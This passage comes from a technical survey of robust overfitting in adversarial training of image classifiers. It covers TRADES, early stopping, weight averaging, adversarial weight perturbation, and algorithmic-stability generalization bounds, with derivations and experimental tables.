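Early stopping also changed the assessment of other methods, above all TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* introduced in 2019. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to change the answer. TRADES gives each part its own term in the training loss. If f(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network assigns to x, the loss on one example is

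g(θ, (x, y)) + λ · max KL( f(x), f(x′) ) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalizes any change in the network's output under attack, whether or not the original output was correct. A larger λ buys robustness at the expense of clean accuracy.

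The published robust error of TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, which the field regarded as a substantial improvement on plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues noticed that the public TRADES code stopped training one epoch after the first drop in the step size. When they ran it to the end, the robust error rose to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping had an error of 42.3% under the same 20-step attack, slightly lower than the published TRADES result. Much of the apparent gain from TRADES therefore came from comparing an early-stopped network with one trained to the end.

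Gowal and colleagues reached a different conclusion after using a validation set to decide when to stop training for both methods. In their final test, they combined AutoAttack with another strong attack that tries each wrong class in turn. Plain adversarial training reached 50.8% robust accuracy over ten runs (with a spread of 0.23 points), and TRADES reached 51.9%.

The choice of attack explains much of the disagreement. Under a weaker 40-step PGD attack, the same two methods scored almost identically, at 53.87% and 53.85%. TRADES led only under the stronger tests, by about one point. Rice and her co-authors had compared the methods under PGD alone. A simpler change, raising the training budget of plain adversarial training from 8/255 to 9.6/255, gave nearly the same gain, reaching 51.8% when tested at 8/255.

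Results for a third method in the same comparison show how much weak attacks can overstate robustness. One large network trained with MART, a variant of TRADES that puts more weight on misclassified examples, had 71.1% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but 60.6% under the stronger tests.

### Penalties and data augmentation

Rice and colleagues then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using the best setting for each. The values below are robust test errors. For early stopping, "last" means the checkpoint selected using the validation set.

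| Method | Best (%) | Last (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with a validation set | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Extra unlabeled images | 40.2 | 47.1 |

(The paper's appendix gives 51.4% for the last error under the ℓ2 penalty. The accompanying difference of 8.8 points matches only the 55.2% of the main text.)

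The penalties are especially relevant to stability theory because an ℓ2 penalty makes the minimizer of a convex problem stable. In these experiments, weak penalties did not prevent robust overfitting. Strong penalties made the training and test curves match, but only because the network performed poorly on both datasets. Such a network looks stable but has high robust error, much like an algorithm that ignores its data.

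Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Both reduced the rise in robust error. But when Rice and her co-authors combined each with early stopping, neither was clearly better than early stopping alone, and stronger settings again over-regularized the network.

Only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping. They came from a set of 500,000 unlabeled pictures, which a standard classifier had labeled. With them, the smoothed error curve stayed fairly flat late in training, but the error on individual epochs varied by almost 10 points, so the 6.9-point gap in the table is mostly noise. With any training method, the lowest of 200 fluctuating values lies below the average of the last five, so a positive difference between best and last does not by itself establish robust overfitting.

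### Weight averaging

The remedies that followed can help by preventing the decline after the peak or by raising the peak. Only a higher peak is an improvement for someone who already uses early stopping, but preventing the decline makes the choice of stopping point less important.

Weight averaging was the first of these remedies to attract several groups at once. Three papers applied it to adversarial training in September and October 2020. The usual form in standard training, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), keeps an equal average of the parameters from some chosen epoch onward. Gowal and his co-authors used an exponential moving average instead. After each training step it becomes

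θ_avg ← τ θ_avg + (1 − τ) θ

with τ slightly below 1. Training continues from θ, and θ_avg serves only for testing. For their strongest networks they set τ = 0.995 per 1,024 training examples. The average then reaches back about 200 updates, or four epochs of CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) used the average differently, frequently resetting the network to its averaged parameters during training.

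Gowal and colleagues found that weight averaging raised the robust accuracy of early-stopped adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by 1.41 points, and switching to TRADES raised it by 1.11 points. When they trained with extra unlabeled images, averaging still added 0.73 points. Every network in the comparison was stopped early, so these are gains in peak accuracy. Averaging also kept accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, whereas the best checkpoint of the network without averaging was easy to miss.

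Weight averaging did not stop robust overfitting. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) tracked the averaged network for longer and found that its robust accuracy declined after the drop in the step size, as more of the average came from parameters that had already overfitted. An average over a few epochs lags behind the current parameters, so it delays the decline and smooths out fluctuations, but it eventually includes only parameters from late in training. The same paper found that averaging still helped when extra data had removed robust overfitting, so its benefit does not come only from delaying the decline.

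For smooth convex losses, averaging the weights equally over the whole training path halves the stability term, which is a partial reason to expect weight averaging to help. But a deep network's loss is not convex, and a four-epoch average does not weight the whole path equally. In later theory, weight averaging is also a limiting case of a method based on the Moreau envelope.

### Self-distillation combined with weight averaging

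Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined SWA with self-distillation, a form of knowledge distillation in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of teacher networks with the same architecture. For an image labelled simply as a cat, a teacher might give a probability of 0.7 to cat, 0.2 to dog and the rest to other animals. Training towards such outputs discourages the student from becoming extremely confident about each attacked training image, so the method smooths the network's outputs as well as its weights.

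AI Scholar's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* summarises a method whose training loss has three terms. The first is the ordinary loss on attacked images. The second pulls the student towards a teacher that has already gone through adversarial training, and the third towards a teacher trained on clean images. The clean teacher is meant to help recover the accuracy on unaltered images that adversarial training loses. The method needs two extra training runs, one of them adversarial, before the student's training can start.

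Chen and colleagues reported gains of 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy and 3.72 to 6.68 points in clean accuracy across five datasets, both norms and three kinds of adversarial training. Robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy by 7 or 8 points on the CIFAR datasets, so the much smaller robust gains were probably measured against early-stopped networks and represent improvements in peak robust accuracy. The larger benefit is in clean accuracy, which early stopping reduces.

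Chen and colleagues also reported that the combination mitigated robust overfitting and gave a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than early stopping. Dong and colleagues proposed that self-distillation helps because the teacher's outputs describe an attacked image more accurately than the original image's label does.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu and his co-authors began by measuring how fast the adversarial loss rose as they moved the trained weights in a random direction, generating new adversarial examples from the training images for each moved network. Earlier attempts had found no clear pattern. They had reused adversarial examples made for the original network, which are weaker against the moved one, so the measured loss was too low. With new examples, the loss was flat around the weights before the best checkpoint and became steadily sharper afterwards,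 as the robust generalization gap grew. Methods with smaller gaps, including early stopping and TRADES, also had a flatter loss around their weights.

A flatter loss landscape correlates with a smaller gap between robust training and test accuracy, but high robust test accuracy also requires a good fit to the training data. Of the methods compared, early stopping produced the flattest landscape and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust test accuracy, because its training accuracy was low.

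Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) builds flatness into training by attacking the weights as well as the images. One training step works as follows:

1. Attack the batch of images with 10 steps of PGD, as usual.
2. Holding the attacked images fixed, move the weights a short way in the direction that raises the batch loss most. Call the movement v. Within each layer, its length is at most a fraction γ of the length of that layer's weights.
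3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the moved weights θ + v.
4. Return to the original weights θ and take the ordinary training step with that gradient.

One gradient step is enough to find v, so AWP adds only about 8% to training time. The limit on v is relative to the size of each layer's weights because that size is not meaningful by itself. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged.

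Wu and colleagues tested AWP on ResNet-18s with 200 epochs of training. The table gives robust accuracy (not error) under 20 steps of PGD.

| Dataset and attack | Plain, best (%) | Plain, last (%) | AWP, best (%) | AWP, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.36 | 44.49 | 59.12 | 55.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.79 | 44.44 | 55.39 | 54.73 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.22 | 20.82 | 30.71 | 30.28 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 66.87 | 65.03 | 72.57 | 67.73 |
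| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.15 | 65.93 | 72.69 | 72.08 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 41.33 | 35.27 | 45.60 | 44.66 |

On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ attack, AWP raised robust accuracy at the last checkpoint by 10.3 points. Of these, 2.6 came from a higher peak and 7.7 from a smaller fall after the peak, so comparing only last checkpoints would overstate AWP's gain over early stopping about fourfold. On SVHN with the ℓ2 attack, the peak rose by 5.7 points, but the fall after it grew from 1.8 to 4.8 points.

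AWP also raised peak robust accuracy when measured with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network (a 34-layer Wide ResNet), the peak rose from 52.60% to 54.04% with plain adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES.

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that small weight perturbations improved the best checkpoint somewhat, while large ones made it significantly worse. It attributed most of AWP's gain to suppressing robust overfitting, which agrees with the split on CIFAR-10.

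The theoretical case for AWP is weaker than the experimental one. Wu and his co-authors appealed to a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to the average loss of randomly perturbed weights. The bound contains the average rise in training loss under random perturbations, and AWP controls the largest rise, which is never smaller than the average. But they also trained networks with random weight perturbations, which target the average directly. Small perturbations gave almost no improvement, and large ones made the networks worse. The bound therefore cannot explain why the adversarial direction works so much better.

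### What later recipes kept

Gowal and his co-authors combined TRADES, weight averaging, a 70-layer Wide ResNet and a smooth activation function. Without extra data, this reached 57.20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, up from an earlier record of 53.74%. The recipes that set new CIFAR-10 records in 2023 and 2024 kept the TRADES loss and weight averaging but also trained on millions of generated images. Weight averaging remained useful because it raises peak robust accuracy even when additional data has already removed the later decline.

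TRADES also remains a common baseline for smaller experiments. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proposes a method that trains against shifts of the whole data distribution as well as changes to single images, and tests a version built on TRADES. It reports the final and best robust accuracy of ResNet-18s on the CIFAR datasets, and the difference between them.

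## The first stability bounds for adversarial training, 2021

The first stability analyses of adversarial training appeared while researchers were testing these remedies. Their main difficulty was that taking the worst case over inputs can make a smooth loss non-smooth.

### Kinks in the adversarial loss of a linear classifier

Take a classifier with one parameter θⱼ per input coordinate, which predicts the label +1 when θ·x is positive and −1 otherwise. Its logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y θ·x)), is smooth in θ. Now let an attacker shift every input coordinate by up to ε. The loss rises as y θ·x falls, so the best attack moves each xⱼ by ε against the sign of yθⱼ. Each such move lowers y θ·x by ε|θⱼ|. Together they lower it by ε‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the parameters. This gives the exact adversarial loss, which *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026)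 also takes as its starting point:

h(θ, (x, y)) = log(1 + exp(−y θ·x + ε‖θ‖₁))

The slope of h with respect to θⱼ is

p · (−y xⱼ + ε sign(θⱼ)), with p = 1/(1 + exp(y θ·x − ε‖θ‖₁))

Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class on the attacked input. When θⱼ crosses zero, the slope jumps by 2εp because the attack reverses direction. For an example with y = +1, the attacker lowers xⱼ if θⱼ is slightly positive and raises it if θⱼ is slightly negative. If all d parameters change sign at once, the gradient jumps by 2εp√d. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072), with ε = 8/255 and p = 1/2, the jump is about 1.7.

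Training also tends to drive parameters towards these kinks. The term ε‖θ‖₁ acts like an ℓ1 penalty and pushes a parameter to zero unless its input coordinate is informative enough about the label. With a constant step size, a parameter pushed to zero keeps crossing it, so two runs on nearly identical data can easily be on opposite sides of the same kink.

Where the kinks occur depends on the norm that limits the attack. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) showed that under ℓ2 attacks the loss of a linear classifier is smooth everywhere except at θ = 0, although the smoothness constant grows in proportion to ε/‖θ‖ near that point. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the loss is smooth only in regions where no parameter changes sign. For ℓ1 attacks, *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) found that the kinks occur where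 two parameters have the same absolute value.

### When the inner problem is strongly concave

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) studied stability for min-max problems in general in *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, which appeared at a conference in 2021. They were mainly interested in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones.

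The analysis compared two algorithms, gradient descent ascent (GDA) and GDmax. GDA simultaneously takes one descent step on the minimizing variable and one ascent step on the maximizing variable. GDmax solves the maximization completely before each descent step. Adversarial training with a strong attack is close to GDmax, since PGD restarts at every step and searches for the worst input for the current parameters.

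GDmax is easy to analyze if the inner problem is strongly concave. Suppose that g, as a function of the attacked input, curves downwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, so that it has a single peak. Suppose also that the gradients of g change by at most β times the change in the parameters or the input. Move the parameters from θ to φ. At the old peak the slope in the input was zero, and it is now at most β‖θ − φ‖. Strong concavity makes the slope at least μ times the distance to the new peak, so the worst-case input moves by at most (β/μ)‖θ − φ‖. (The same estimate holds if the budget ε cuts off the peak.)

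The gradient of h is the gradient of g at the worst-case input. When the parameters move from φ to θ, this gradient changes by at most β‖θ − φ‖ from the change in parameters and at most β(β/μ)‖θ − φ‖ from the resulting change in the worst-case input. The worst-case input can therefore no longer jump, and h is smooth with constant β(1 + β/μ). If h is also convex in θ, the argument for smooth losses applies, and Xiao and colleagues summarized the result as a bound of order LαT/n. If the problem is also μ-strongly convex in θ, Farnia and Ozdaglar bounded the generalization gap of GDmax by 2L²/(μn) for any number of steps, the same bound as for the exact minimizer of a penalized loss.

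For losses that are nonconvex in θ, they used step sizes of c/t and bounded the gap for GDmax at order T^(a/(a+1))/n, with a = βc(1 + β/(2μ)). Flatter peaks mean a smaller μ and a larger a. With βc = 1, β/μ = 10, 50,000 examples and 10 million steps, the expression is about 20, compared with 0.06 for standard training under the same conditions. For GDA, the exponent uses a = βc, so the value stays near 0.06, and the bound does not require concavity. This is because GDA never takes a maximum, and its joint update of both variables is as smooth as g.

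### Why networks do not satisfy the assumption

Strong concavity fails even for the linear classifier. Its logistic loss is convex in the input, so the worst input lies at a corner of the permitted range, and a small change in θ can move it to another corner. ReLU networks are linear on each of many regions of the input space, and the cross-entropy of linear scores is convex, so within each region the loss lacks the downward curvature that the argument requires. Across regions, Mądry and his co-authors found that PGD runs from different starting points ended in different places, which would not happen if the loss had a single peak.

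Farnia and Ozdaglar acknowledged that without strong concavity the maximized loss is generally nonsmooth, and that their method gives no bound for GDmax in that case. Xiao and colleagues added that a bound of order LαT/n does not fit the evidence in any case, because it is the same as the bound for standard training, and adversarial training generalizes much worse.

### Simultaneous updates against full maximization

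Farnia and Ozdaglar tested the comparison on GANs trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA for 100,000 iterations. One version took one ascent step per descent step. The other took 100, with an ascent learning rate five times higher, to approximate full maximization. The training and test values of the min-max objective stayed close with single steps, but with 100 steps a considerable gap appeared after 30,000 iterations and grew until about 60,000.

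This is weak evidence about adversarial training. A discriminator persists from step to step and can memorize the training images if it receives 100 times as many updates, whereas a PGD perturbation applies to one image and is restarted each time. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, noted that GANs and adversarial training pose different min-max problems. Rice and her colleagues saw robust overfitting even in networks trained with a single-step attack, so a short attack alone does not prevent it. Free adversarial training, which updates perturbations and parameters together, is closer to GDA.

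Simultaneous updates are not always more stable either. On a convex–concave problem that is linear in each variable, Farnia and Ozdaglar found that the generalization gap of stochastic GDA grew exponentially for 15,000 iterations, until the variables reached the edge of the permitted region. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* criticized their corresponding bound because it also grows exponentially, and noted that all of Farnia and Ozdaglar's bounds hold only in expectation.

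### The nonsmooth bound applied to adversarial training

Xing and colleagues dropped the concavity assumption. If g is convex in θ at every input, then so is h, because the largest of several convex functions is convex. The bound of Bassily and his co-authors for convex losses with kinks therefore carries over directly and gives a parameter distance of order

Lα√T + LαT/n

For standard training on the same smooth loss, the first term is absent.

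Xing and his co-authors also proved a matching lower bound, using a standard loss that is smooth and convex. They adapted the construction of Bassily and his co-authors so that the attacker breaks the ties between coordinates, rather than the designer of the problem. The attacker uses its budget on one of the tied coordinates, and the gradient step decreases that coordinate. The construction still needs a special starting point.

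An imperfect attack makes the upper bound worse. The convex argument relies on true subgradients of h, but a training step on a suboptimal attacked input does not use one. If the attack finds an input within Δ of the worst one, and C limits how fast the parameter gradient changes with the input, the bound gains a term of order CΔαT, which grows linearly with training time and does not shrink with more data.

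The evidence for this effect is mixed. In simulated linear regression with ε = 0.4, adding random errors to the attack raised the average generalization gap from 0.063 to 0.068 over 100 repetitions. The gap varied by about 0.2 between repetitions, so this increase could be noise, although test loss rose from 4.929 to 4.940, which was more than its random error. On CIFAR-10, the gap for networks trained with a single-step attack could be much larger than for networks trained with 5-step PGD at a similar training accuracy. But Xing and his co-authors tested each network with the attack used to train it, so the two gaps measure different things.

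For nonconvex losses, they assumed step sizes of c/t and obtained a bound of order (T/n)^(βc/(βc+1)), compared with T^(βc/(βc+1))/n for standard training. They connected this to early stopping, because the bound is smaller with fewer steps. But the bound is small only when T is much smaller than n, which means less than one epoch. With βc = 1, it is about 14 after 200 epochs, ignoring constants. Early stopping on CIFAR-10 happens at around epoch 100, and the bound does not explain that timing.

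### Injecting noise to avoid the kinks

Xing and his co-authors identified two sources of kinks. The first consists of special parameter values, such as θ near zero in a linear model. The second comes from fitting the data too well. When the loss on an example is close to zero and flat, no direction of attack is better than another, and the computed attack becomes unstable. Linear regression with squared error shows both. Under ℓ∞ attacks, its adversarial loss is

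(|θ·x − y| + ε‖θ‖₁)²

which has a kink wherever a parameter is zero and another wherever the model fits the example exactly. The second kind is suggestive because it would appear late in training, as robust overfitting does. The logistic loss of a linear classifier has no such kink, however, because it never reaches zero and the direction of the attack depends only on θ and the label.

Since the kinks occupy a thin set, a small random shift will usually move the parameters off it. The proposed algorithm performs these steps at each iteration:

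1. Add Gaussian noise to every parameter, and separately to every coordinate of the chosen training input.
2. Attack the noisy input, using the noisy parameters.
3. Compute the gradient at the noisy parameters and the attacked input.
4. Apply that gradient to the original parameters, without the noise, and project the result back into a ball of radius r.

Let P be the probability that the noisy parameters and input still land too close to a kink. For a small enough step size, the guarantee on the expected distance between two runs is of order

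(√P + 1/√n) α√T + (Δ + 1/n + P) αT

treating L as a constant. If the attack is exact and P is below 1/n, the α√T term shrinks by a factor of √n, and the bound returns to nearly its smooth value. With 50,000 examples and 200 epochs, the first term falls from about 3,200α to about 14α, roughly, while the term αT/n stays at 200α.

The new bound helps only if P is very small, because the term PαT alone exceeds the original α√T once P is larger than 1/√T, or about 3 in 10,000 for the run just described. The theorem guarantees only that P tends to zero as n grows. In the proof for linear regression, the bound on P contains terms proportional to the size of the noise, so the noise must be small as well. The neighbourhood of the kinks that the proof excludes must be even smaller than the noise, and the largest permitted step size is proportional to the width of that neighbourhood. The noise also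 adds an error to the training loss in proportion to its size.

ℓ∞ attacks are harder to handle. Let ζ/ξ be the ratio of that width to the size of the noise. Under an ℓ2 attack, the noisy parameters need only avoid a small ball around the origin, which they hit with probability of order (ζ/ξ)^d. Under an ℓ∞ attack, every one of the d parameters must stay away from zero, and the chance of a failure is of order dζ/ξ. With d = 3,072 and a ratio of 1 in 10,000, the first probability is practically zero and the second is about 0.3.

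The theorem covers linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss, with inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. It does not contradict the lower bound, because it holds only for typical pairs of training sets, while uniform stability must hold for every pair. Another theorem covers two-layer networks, but only very wide ones trained by full-batch gradient descent on the hidden layer. It also requires the number of training examples, n, to be much larger than d², where d is the input dimension. CIFAR-10 does not meet this condition, since n is 50,000 and d² is about 9.4 million.

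### What the noise did in experiments

In a simulated regression problem with 10 parameters, Xing and his co-authors estimated the smoothness constant by dividing the change in the gradient between successive steps by the change in the parameters. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 reduced the average ratio from 179 to 168 and its 99.9th percentile from 323 to 234. The noise therefore mainly reduced the extreme values, as the theory predicts for kinks. However, successive steps used different batches of data, so differences between batches also contributed to each ratio.

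For CIFAR-10 they trained a narrow 34-layer residual network for 100 epochs. They added Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to the spread of each layer's weights, and counted random crops and flips of the images as noise in the data. The table shows robust accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Training | Attack | Crops and flips | Weight noise | Train (%) | Test (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
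| Plain | ℓ2, 0.5 | No | No | 97.2 | 55.5 | 41.7 |
| Plain | ℓ2, 0.5 | Yes | No | 72.5 | 52.7 | 19.8 |
| Plain | ℓ2, 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 69.3 | 54.7 | 14.6 |
| Plain | ℓ∞, 8/255 | No | No | 75.5 | 37.1 | 38.5 |
| Plain | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Yes | No | 50.5 | 36.2 | 14.3 |
| Plain | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Yes | Yes | 47.9 | 37.6 | 10.3 |
| TRADES | ℓ2, 0.5 | No | No | 91.4 | 51.6 | 39.9 |
| TRADES | ℓ2, 0.5 | Yes | No | 67.6 | 57.0 | 10.6 |
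| TRADES | ℓ2, 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 65.9 | 61.5 | 4.4 |

The gap narrows at every step, as the theory predicts. With plain adversarial training, most of the change comes from lower training accuracy. Crops and flips cut the ℓ∞ gap by 24 points, while test accuracy fell by almost 1 point. Weight noise then raised test accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered training accuracy by 2.5 points. Xing and his co-authors said they aimed to reduce the gap without losing test accuracy, and by that standard the weight noise succeeded. The noise clearly improved test accuracy only with TRADES, where the gain was 4.5 points.

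They did not report best and last checkpoints separately, so the experiment does not show whether noise prevents the fall in robust accuracy late in training. Wu and his co-authors had also tried random perturbations of the weights, with larger networks, and found that small perturbations gave almost no benefit. Any regularizer would produce a smaller gap, so these results do not establish that the noise works by avoiding kinks.

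### The missing perturbation size

Xiao and colleagues objected in 2022 that the bound Lα√T + LαT/n does not depend on ε. It therefore cannot explain why adversarial training generalizes well when ε is close to zero, where it is almost the same as standard training, but badly when ε = 16/255.

In the linear classifier, each kink changes the slope by 2εp, so the kinks shrink with ε. The nonsmooth argument does not use this fact and replaces every difference between two gradients with its largest possible value, 2L. The constant L depends on ε to some extent, because it must hold at every attacked input, and Xing and colleagues' estimates of L for linear regression increase with ε. But L does not fall to zero with ε, so the term Lα√T remains even when there is no attack.

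Their lower bound does not answer the objection, even though its construction works with a very small ε. The construction needs a standard loss sharp enough for a shift of ε in one coordinate to decide which coordinate is largest, so a smaller ε requires a larger smoothness constant. For a fixed smooth loss, the instability caused by the attack should disappear as ε goes to zero, but a bound can show this only if it accounts for the size of the gradient's jumps.

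## A bound that grows with the perturbation size, 2022

In the same 2022 paper, Xiao and colleagues answered their own objection by measuring how far the gradient of h can jump. Like Xing and his co-authors, they assumed that the standard loss g is smooth, then calculated how much of that smoothness the attack destroys. The amount is proportional to ε, so their bound reduces to the one for standard training when there is no attack.

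### How far the gradient can jump

The argument assumes that g is L-Lipschitz in θ and that its gradient changes at a limited rate, both when the parameters move and when the input moves:

‖∇_θ g(θ₁, z) − ∇_θ g(θ₂, z)‖ ≤ L_θ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

‖∇_θ g(θ, z₁) − ∇_θ g(θ, z₂)‖ ≤ L_z ‖z₁ − z₂‖

The distance between inputs uses the attack's norm (ℓ∞, for example), and all other distances are Euclidean.

Now let z₁ be the worst-case input for θ₁ and z₂ the worst-case input for θ₂, both starting from the same example z. The gradient of h at θ₁ is the gradient of g at (θ₁, z₁). To get from there to (θ₂, z₂), first change the parameters and then the input. Changing the parameters alters the gradient by at most L_θ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Both attacked inputs lie within ε of z, so they are at most 2ε apart, and changing the input alters the gradient by at most 2L_zε. Therefore

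‖∇h(θ₁, z) − ∇h(θ₂, z)‖ ≤ L_θ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2L_zε

If several inputs tie for worst, a subgradient of h is an average of the gradients at those inputs, and the inequality still holds. Xiao and his co-authors took the inequality from earlier work on the loss landscape of adversarial training. They called a function η-approximately β-smooth if its gradients at any two points differ by at most η plus β times the distance between the points. The adversarial loss satisfies this with β = L_θ and η = 2L_zε. With η = 0 the definition reduces to ordinary smoothness. Any L-Lipschitz function satisfies it with η = 2L, so it is stronger than the Lipschitz condition only when η is below 2L.

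For a linear classifier with logistic loss, the standard gradient at θ = 0 is −yx/2. Moving every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by s changes this gradient by s√3072/2, or about 27.7s, so L_z is at least 27.7 for ℓ∞ attacks. With L_z = 27.7 and ε = 8/255, 2L_zε is about 1.7, which is exactly the size of the jump in the adversarial gradient when all the parameters change sign at once. The estimate is therefore tight for this classifier near θ = 0. Even a small ε can matter because L_z grows with the square root of the input dimension.

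Networks with ReLU activations do not satisfy the assumptions, because the kinks in ReLU make the gradient of g jump even without an attack. Xiao and his co-authors cited results that very wide networks are nearly smooth. L_z must also hold for every θ that training might reach, and even for the linear classifier it can grow with the size of the weights.

### One step on a shared example

For a smooth convex loss, a gradient step on a shared example never moves two runs farther apart. For an approximately smooth convex loss, the step increases the distance between them by at most αη. The proof closely follows the one for smooth losses and contains more than the paper used.

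An approximately smooth function rises above its tangent plane by at most βr²/2 + ηr at distance r. So at a point where the gradient has length G > η, the function must be at least (G − η)²/(2β) above its minimum. Subtract from h its tangent plane at θ. Convexity puts the minimum of the new function at θ, and its gradient at φ is ∇h(φ) − ∇h(θ). Apply the estimate there, do the same with θ and φ exchanged, and add the results. With G now standing for ‖∇h(θ) − ∇h(φ)‖, this gives

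⟨∇h(θ) − ∇h(φ), θ − φ⟩ ≥ (G − η)²/β whenever G > η

Let δ be the distance between the runs before the step and δ⁺ the distance after it. If G ≤ η, the triangle inequality gives δ⁺ ≤ δ + αη immediately. If G > η, then

(δ⁺)² ≤ δ² − (2α/β)(G − η)² + α²G²

For α ≤ 1/β, the right-hand side is at most δ² + α²η² + (2α/β)η(G − η). Approximate smoothness gives G − η ≤ βδ, so this is at most δ² + 2αηδ + α²η² = (δ + αη)². Hence δ⁺ ≤ δ + αη in both cases.

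The rest works as it did for Hardt and his co-authors, except that a shared step can now add up to αη to the distance. Adding up the steps and multiplying by L gives the main theorem:

E[R_D(θᵀ) − R_S(θᵀ)] ≤ L(η + 2L/n) · Σₜ αₜ

For adversarial training, η = 2L_zε. When ε = 0, the bound reduces to the one for standard training. When ε is positive, the term 2LL_zε Σₜ αₜ does not shrink as n grows, so the guarantee worsens with training time even with unlimited data. Adding the usual optimization error to this bound gives a total that first falls and then rises with T, and Xiao and colleagues used this total to derive a best stopping time.

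The theorem also suggests that lowering L_z would help, and the paper proposed smoother activation functions such as SiLU.

### Linear growth is not necessary

In the convex theorem the ε term grows linearly in T, whereas the older nonsmooth bound contains only √T. With a constant step size, the distance bound ηαT exceeds 2Lα√T after (2L/η)² steps, and the older bound, which does not depend on ε, is then tighter.

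The paper's own inequality gives a better result if one adds up squared distances instead of distances. For α ≤ 1/β, the expression above satisfies

(δ⁺)² ≤ δ² + α²[G² − 2(G − η)²] ≤ δ² + 2α²η²

because the bracket is largest at G = 2η. (When G ≤ η, convexity alone gives an increase of at most α²η².) Each shared step therefore adds a fixed amount to the squared distance, as in the argument of Bassily and colleagues. Including the steps on the differing example gives

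E[δ_T] ≤ √2 · ηα√T + 2Lα√(T/n) + 2LαT/n

After the first epoch the middle term is no larger than the last, so the bound has order ηα√T + LαT/n. This is the nonsmooth bound with L replaced by η in the term that does not depend on n. That term vanishes with ε, as it should, and the bound never grows faster than the older one. So for convex losses, the linear growth in the older bound comes from how its proof adds up the steps.

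### Strongly convex and nonconvex losses

The paper proved three versions of the bound. Here β = L_θ, η = 2L_zε, and B is the largest possible value of the loss.

| Shape of h in θ | Step sizes | Bound on the expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | αₜ ≤ 1/β | L(η + 2L/n) Σₜ αₜ |
| μ-strongly convex | αₜ ≤ 1/β | Lη/μ + 2L²/(μn) |
| Nonconvex, 0 ≤ h ≤ B | αₜ ≤ 1/(βt) | [BL_θ + (2L² + Lηn)T] / (β(n − 1)) |

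Under strong convexity, each shared step multiplies the distance by 1 − αμ and then adds αη, so the total stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts. Xiao and his co-authors concluded that robust overfitting would disappear for such losses, although adversarial training would still generalize worse than standard training by an amount of order η. That amount comes from the analysis of SGD and is absent from the bound for the exact minimizer of a strongly convex training loss. By an argument that goes back to Bousquet and Elisseeff, the minimizer's generalization gap is at most 2L²/(μn), whether or not the loss has kinks.

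For nonconvex losses the inner product is no help, and the triangle inequality gives

δ⁺ ≤ (1 + αβ)δ + αη

As in standard training, the proof uses step sizes of at most c/t and the chance that SGD has not met the differing example in the first t₀ steps. For any t₀ from 1 to n, the gap is at most

Bt₀/(n − 1) + (2L² + Lηn)/(β(n − 1)) · (T/t₀)^(βc)

The theorem in the table sets t₀ = 1 and c = 1/β.

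Convexity makes a large difference to the stability bound when the step sizes are the same. Xiao and his co-authors remarked that it makes no major difference, since both bounds contain a term that grows like ηT, but the two bounds use different step sizes. With the nonconvex theorem's step sizes, 1/(βt), the sum of the step sizes in the convex theorem is only about (ln T)/β. After 10 million steps, the coefficient of η is about 17L/β in the convex bound and 10 million times L/β in the nonconvex bound.

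The convergence guarantee is also weaker. For SGD with a constant step size of 1/√T on a nonconvex, approximately smooth loss, the paper shows only that the squared gradient norm falls to a level of order η² + ησ, where σ measures the noise in the stochastic gradients, and taking more steps does not lower that level.

### Why the 2024 paper quotes a different bound

In their 2024 paper, Xiao and colleagues quote the nonconvex result as order T^q ε + T^q/n with q < 1, while the 2022 theorem has T in place of T^q. Both bounds come from the general formula with t₀ = 1 and differ only in step size. The exponent q equals βc, which is below 1 when the step sizes are smaller than 1/(βt) and equals 1 in the 2022 theorem.

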